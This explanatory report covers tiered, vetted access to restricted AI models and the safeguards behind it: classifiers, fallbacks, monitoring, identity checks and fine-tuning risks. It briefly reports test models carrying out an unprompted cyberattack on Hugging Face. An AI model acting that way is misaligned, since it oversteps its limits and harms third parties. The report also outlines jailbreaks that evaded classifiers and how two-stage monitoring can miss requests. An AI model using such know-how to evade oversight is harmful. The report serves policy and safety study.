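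The arrangement grew out of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which in April gave an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) invited applications for three tiers of access. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), explains who can apply. Individual researchers can apply for Defense Access, which covers work such as responding to intrusions and analysing malware. Only organisations can get Red Team Access, which adds penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). Glasswing members move to the third tier, Specialized Access. Higher tiers have fewer blocks and stricter security requirements.

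OpenAI started vetting cybersecurity users in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). OpenAI says its current programme, Daybreak, has two tiers above ordinary access. In the Blue tier, which individuals can apply for, some models, such as GPT-6 Sol, refuse less often. The Red tier, which is open only to organisations, does the same for the newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and adds specialised cybersecurity models. The most advanced of those, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval. Approved users still get the standard safeguards until an administrator enables Daybreak and someone turns it on for a request.

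Google's equivalent is the Fairwind Program, which it launched in September with more than 650 partners. Flynn (2026) says in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms get priority access to Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a model specialised in finding and fixing software flaws. Google DeepMind (2026) built that model's predecessor on Flash, a relatively cheap line of models, so the restricted model isn't always a developer's largest.

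The biology programmes are newer. Anthropic has one for life scientists. OpenAI lets vetted organisations use its main models for biology and takes separate applications for GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model, according to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Google also gives trusted researchers wider access, which it classes as "low-risk" restricted releases in its safety framework, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026).

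A developer can lift restrictions for a user in one field and keep them in others. For users in its biology programme, Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. This resembles switching on a single GRAM module, except that the controls are outside the model.

### Checking who is asking

OpenAI asks applicants about their organisation and the defensive work they want to do, and says no contract or purchase guarantees access. Google runs background checks on an applicant's security history and "record of ethical operations", according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

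Even if a developer approves the right organisation, somebody else might use its account. Google requires a login method that resists phishing, limits access to internal security teams and makes partners keep track of which employees use the model. Anthropic's Defense Access members have until 15 December 2026 to adopt a similar login and stop using API keys, the secret strings that programs use to identify themselves. Anyone who copies a key can use it, as with the password on a password-locked model. OpenAI accepts requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved internet addresses. Both OpenAI and Google forbid customers from passing their access on to others.

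A developer can restrict a capability to certain users only if it can check who qualifies. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after the government lifted the order.

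### Screening requests and answers

Users without special access can still ask Fable about security, but smaller AI systems called classifiers check the request and the answer for dangerous work. When they flag something, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead, and the user is told.

Anthropic sets the classifiers to block more than the dangerous requests. A request to build a chain of software exploits is clearly harmful, while a request to find vulnerabilities could come from an attacker or a defender. The classifiers also block a "safety margin" of requests beyond these that are probably harmless, so a user who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material in the margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release.

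Running a second AI model on every conversation would be expensive, so Anthropic screens in two stages. NeuralTrust, a company that sells security for AI systems, describes the design used for Claude Opus 5. A probe reads the model's internal activity in all conversations, and a language-model classifier examines only the ones the probe flags. Suppose the probe adds 1% to the computing cost of an answer and the classifier adds 25%. If the probe passes on 5% of conversations, the average extra cost is

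1% + 0.05 × 25% = 2.25%

compared with 25% for running the classifier on everything. The disadvantage is that a dangerous request gets through if either stage misses it. If the probe catches 99% of such requests and the classifier recognises 95% of those, the system catches about 94%. The probe therefore has to be very sensitive, and the classifier has to sort out most of the false alarms.

#### How well the classifiers work

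The published tests of Fable 5 are encouraging but mostly involved testers with limited time. Anthropic reports that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Another outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 published jailbreaks, and it complied with none of the requests.

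Anthropic also had an automated attacker attempt simple offensive tasks over 400 turns, restarting whenever the safeguards stopped it. Fable 5 resisted better than the company's earlier public models. On more complex and realistic tasks, Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks at release.

Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found that their strongest jailbreak evaded Anthropic's classifiers at least 92% of the time. They used science questions and an earlier model, while most of the Fable tests were about cybersecurity, so both results may be right. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

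Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them, and their report led to the government's order. The researchers had not gained any skill unique to Fable, because weaker models could do the same tasks when Anthropic tested them. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the exploit, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

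A retrained classifier now blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, though this figure doesn't cover other techniques. The new classifier also flags ordinary coding and debugging requests more often.

After this episode, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much more they let a user do than existing tools do, how many kinds of attack they work for, how little effort they need, and how easily others could discover them. The first criterion is especially useful for judging a cap, because a jailbreak that produces only what any free model would produce hasn't raised the skill available to an attacker.

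#### Harmless requests that get blocked

At launch, Fable 5's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Attackers are rare, so even at a low rate, nearly everyone affected is innocent. Suppose 100 out of a million sessions are malicious and the classifiers catch 99 of them. If they flag 5% of all sessions, or 50,000, only about one flagged session in 500 is malicious. A developer therefore can't treat a flag as proof of bad intent, and sending the request to a weaker model is a milder response than closing the account.

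Biology users had the most trouble, because Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. An August update cut these blocks by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable could then help interpret laboratory results and teach biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional research and drug development.

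In cybersecurity, much of the improvement came from changing the rules. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than with Fable 5, partly because the company now allowed the model to look for vulnerabilities. Anthropic describes Opus 5's safeguards as the same as Fable 5's except that they allow everyone to search for flaws in source code. The company expected Opus 5's safeguards to intervene about 85% less often, which suggests that such searches accounted for most of the blocked requests. A fall in interventions is therefore poor evidence that a classifier has become better at telling attackers from defenders.

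The safeguards also lower Fable's scores on tests that have little to do with attacks. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos scored 60.9%. The difference was much smaller for version 5.2 on a test of scientific research, where Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos scored 75.3%.

### Watching how people use the model

A classifier that checks one conversation at a time may miss an attack spread across many. Anthropic therefore keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days by default, to look for such attacks and for new jailbreaks. It says that it does not train on this data and that it logs every time an employee views it.

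Some businesses can't accept this because their conversations contain confidential material. For them, Anthropic is introducing a system that runs automated checks on data stored in the customer's own cloud. By default, the customer does any human review. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without data retention, which presumably makes Anthropic less likely to notice a slow attack from one of their accounts.

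Vetted users accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026). This exchange is sensible because the classifiers now block little of what these users request, and monitoring is the main way to notice if one of them abuses this access.

A developer can also limit a model without telling the user. Fable 5 launched with hidden restrictions on work to develop advanced language models. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). After criticism, Anthropic apologised and made the restrictions visible. Hidden limits may be harder to get around, but neither honest users nor outside testers can tell whether a poor answer was deliberately weakened.

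### Weaker models as the lower tier

When Fable sends a flagged request to another model, the second model's ability sets the level of the answer. For most Claude products, flagged cybersecurity questions go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions go to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. This arrangement is the nearest thing in wide use to a model that is excellent in general but less able in a few subjects. Anthropic can set the level by choosing the second model, without damaging Fable.

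The choice of fallback is limited to the models the developer has, and the fallback can change without anyone altering the main model. In July 2026, Anthropic switched the biology fallback from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, which raised the level of capability available to ordinary Fable users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 10.2 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8 at tasks such as working out molecular structures, and 7.7 points higher at tasks such as predicting how changes to a protein affect its function.

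Anthropic has also tried to make some of its weaker models worse at cybersecurity in particular. In April 2026, it said that while training Opus 4.7 it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". It didn't explain in the announcement how it did this or how much skill the attempt removed. For Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the company instead avoided training the models on cybersecurity tasks.

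Opus 5 still became much better at those tasks as its general ability improved. In a test on open-source software, it found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, according to Quartz (2026). But it turned them into working exploits in only 4 challenges, while Mythos 5 did so in 13. Finding a flaw seems to depend mostly on understanding code, which a good coding model needs, while exploiting it may depend more on specialised practice. Leaving out that practice can apparently hold back some parts of a dual-use skill, but a model learns the rest from its other training.

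The gap doesn't stay open for long. Opus 5.5 came out only weeks after Mythos 5.1. With its safeguards off, it scored higher than that restricted model on all three of these tests:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| CVE Rediscovery (cybersecurity) | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

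Anthropic gives the public version of Opus 5.5 safeguards that block most cybersecurity work. A weaker model can serve as a lower tier with little supervision only while its skill stays below the dangerous level, and each new generation brings the cheaper models closer to that level.

### What each kind of access demands

Classifiers, identity checks and monitoring run on the developer's computers, so the developer can improve them within weeks of somebody finding a weakness, as Anthropic did after the Amazon report. They also work even if the model has the full skill. This makes them the most practical way to limit users who can only send prompts.

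A developer that lets customers fine-tune the model has to do more than screen the data they upload, because even harmless examples can weaken refusals, unlock a password-locked model or restore unlearned knowledge. The developer also has to test each customer's finished copy on the capped subject, using fine-tuning and a range of prompts, and keep the classifiers running when the customer uses it. It may need to recheck any probe that reads the model's internal activity, because fine-tuning can change that activity. If this is too expensive to do for every customer, the developer could offer fine-tuning only on a model that lacks the skill.

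None of the safeguards outside the model work if someone gets the weights. Since Fable and Mythos are the same model, anyone who stole Fable would also have Mythos, apart from any differences in refusal training, which is easy to undo. A developer could reduce this risk by using GRAM and deleting the sensitive modules from the copies that serve the public. It would still need to guard the complete model, but on fewer machines.

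The table below shows the methods and the three kinds of access. "Tested" means an experiment measured the result, and "inferred" means the result follows from how the method works. Researchers usually ran the fine-tuning tests on weights they held, so the third column assumes a service that allows the same training.

| Method | Prompts only | Fine-tuning service | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handicapped chess engine | Limits average strength (tested) | Does not apply | One setting restores full strength (tested) |
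| Imitating weaker players | Holds if the operator fixes the settings (inferred) | Fails with stronger games (inferred) | Can rise above the players copied (tested) |
| Role-play prompt | Fails easily (tested) | Fails (inferred) | Fails (inferred) |
| Refusal training | Jailbreaks weaken it (tested) | Fails (tested) | Fails (tested) |
| Password lock | Mixed results (tested) | Fails after a few examples (tested) | Fails (tested) |
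| Unlearning | Often holds, with known exceptions (tested) | Usually fails, though the newest methods last longer (tested) | The same (tested) |
| Data filtering | Holds unless the user supplies the material (tested) | Attacker has to teach the subject (tested) | The same (tested) |
| GRAM with the module deleted | Holds unless the user supplies the material (inferred) | Attacker has to teach the subject (tested) | The same (tested) |
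| Tiered language model | Holds without the key (tested in small models) | Attacker has to teach the subject (tested in small models) | The same, unless someone finds the key (partly tested) |
| Classifiers with a weaker fallback | Mostly holds (tested) | Depends on checks of each copy (inferred) | Fails (inferred) |

The methods that are hardest for someone with the model's weights to undo also deny the skill to everyone who uses that copy. A developer can still give users different levels of capability by publishing a model trained on filtered data and keeping one trained on the full data on its own computers for vetted users.

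### Arguments for tiers

Tiers let defenders use skills that would be dangerous to release to everyone. Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. OpenBSD's maintainers have since fixed it. A model capped at a level safe for the public might never have found it.

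In biology, the same request can serve a beneficial or harmful purpose. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that sees only the text may be unable to tell such work from an attempt to cause harm. The best argument for vetting users as well as screening their requests is that knowing who is asking adds information the request doesn't contain.

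Strict safeguards can also get a model to the public sooner. Anthropic says that waiting for more precise biology classifiers would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including the great majority who never ask about biology. Early access also gives defenders time to fix their systems before attackers get similar tools, a period Flynn calls an "adaptation window". OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* makes the same case for people who work to prevent and detect biological threats.

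### Arguments against tiers

Vetting gives a few AI companies great power over who can defend themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (June 2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, which by then was available to more than 200 companies and governments. A security company that gets the best model early has an advantage over its competitors. Mythos 5.1 was at first open only to organisations in the United States, and Fairwind applicants must be Google Cloud customers.

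Individuals can now get some access from Anthropic and OpenAI through public application processes, which partly addresses this criticism. Anthropic also offers Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos to scan code and suggest fixes. Its customers benefit from the model's skill but can't give the model arbitrary instructions. Still, the companies decide what counts as legitimate research, and researchers without an employer can't apply for the top tiers.

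Access can narrow as well as widen over time. In April, OpenAI planned to verify thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In September, it limited the most advanced cybersecurity skills of its new model, Astra, to a handful of partners (Fortune, 2026). The tighter limit is a reasonable response to a more capable model, but it leaves most defenders with weaker tools when attacks may be getting stronger.

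Widening access has a cost too, because every approved organisation is another place where something can go wrong. Suppose each one has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of letting an attacker use its account. With 650 organisations, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999^650 ≈ 48%

With 5,000, it is about 99%. The real risk per organisation is unknown, and monitoring may catch intruders before they do much harm. Still, anyone running a large programme should expect some failures.

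Honest users can also cause harm by accident, because looser safeguards remove a check on the model's own actions. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing planned and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face without being told to. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has had incidents in outside partners' test environments, and now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of precautions.

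One company's restrictions matter less if an attacker can download a comparable model. In July, Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 ranked fourth on a general index of model ability, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A White House adviser said Moonshot had built it by distilling Fable 5, but some experts doubted this because Fable had been public for only a few weeks. Anthropic uses classifiers and other measures against distillation, partly because a distilled copy might have no safeguards.

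Kimi K3's high general ranking doesn't prove that it matches Mythos at cyberattacks, since the Opus 5 results show that general ability and skill at cyberattacks can diverge. But any gap between the models probably lasts months, not years, so restricting one model mainly delays attackers. The delay is more useful in cybersecurity, where a defender can find a flaw and fix it permanently before attackers catch up. Biology offers fewer permanent fixes, and developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than a few months.
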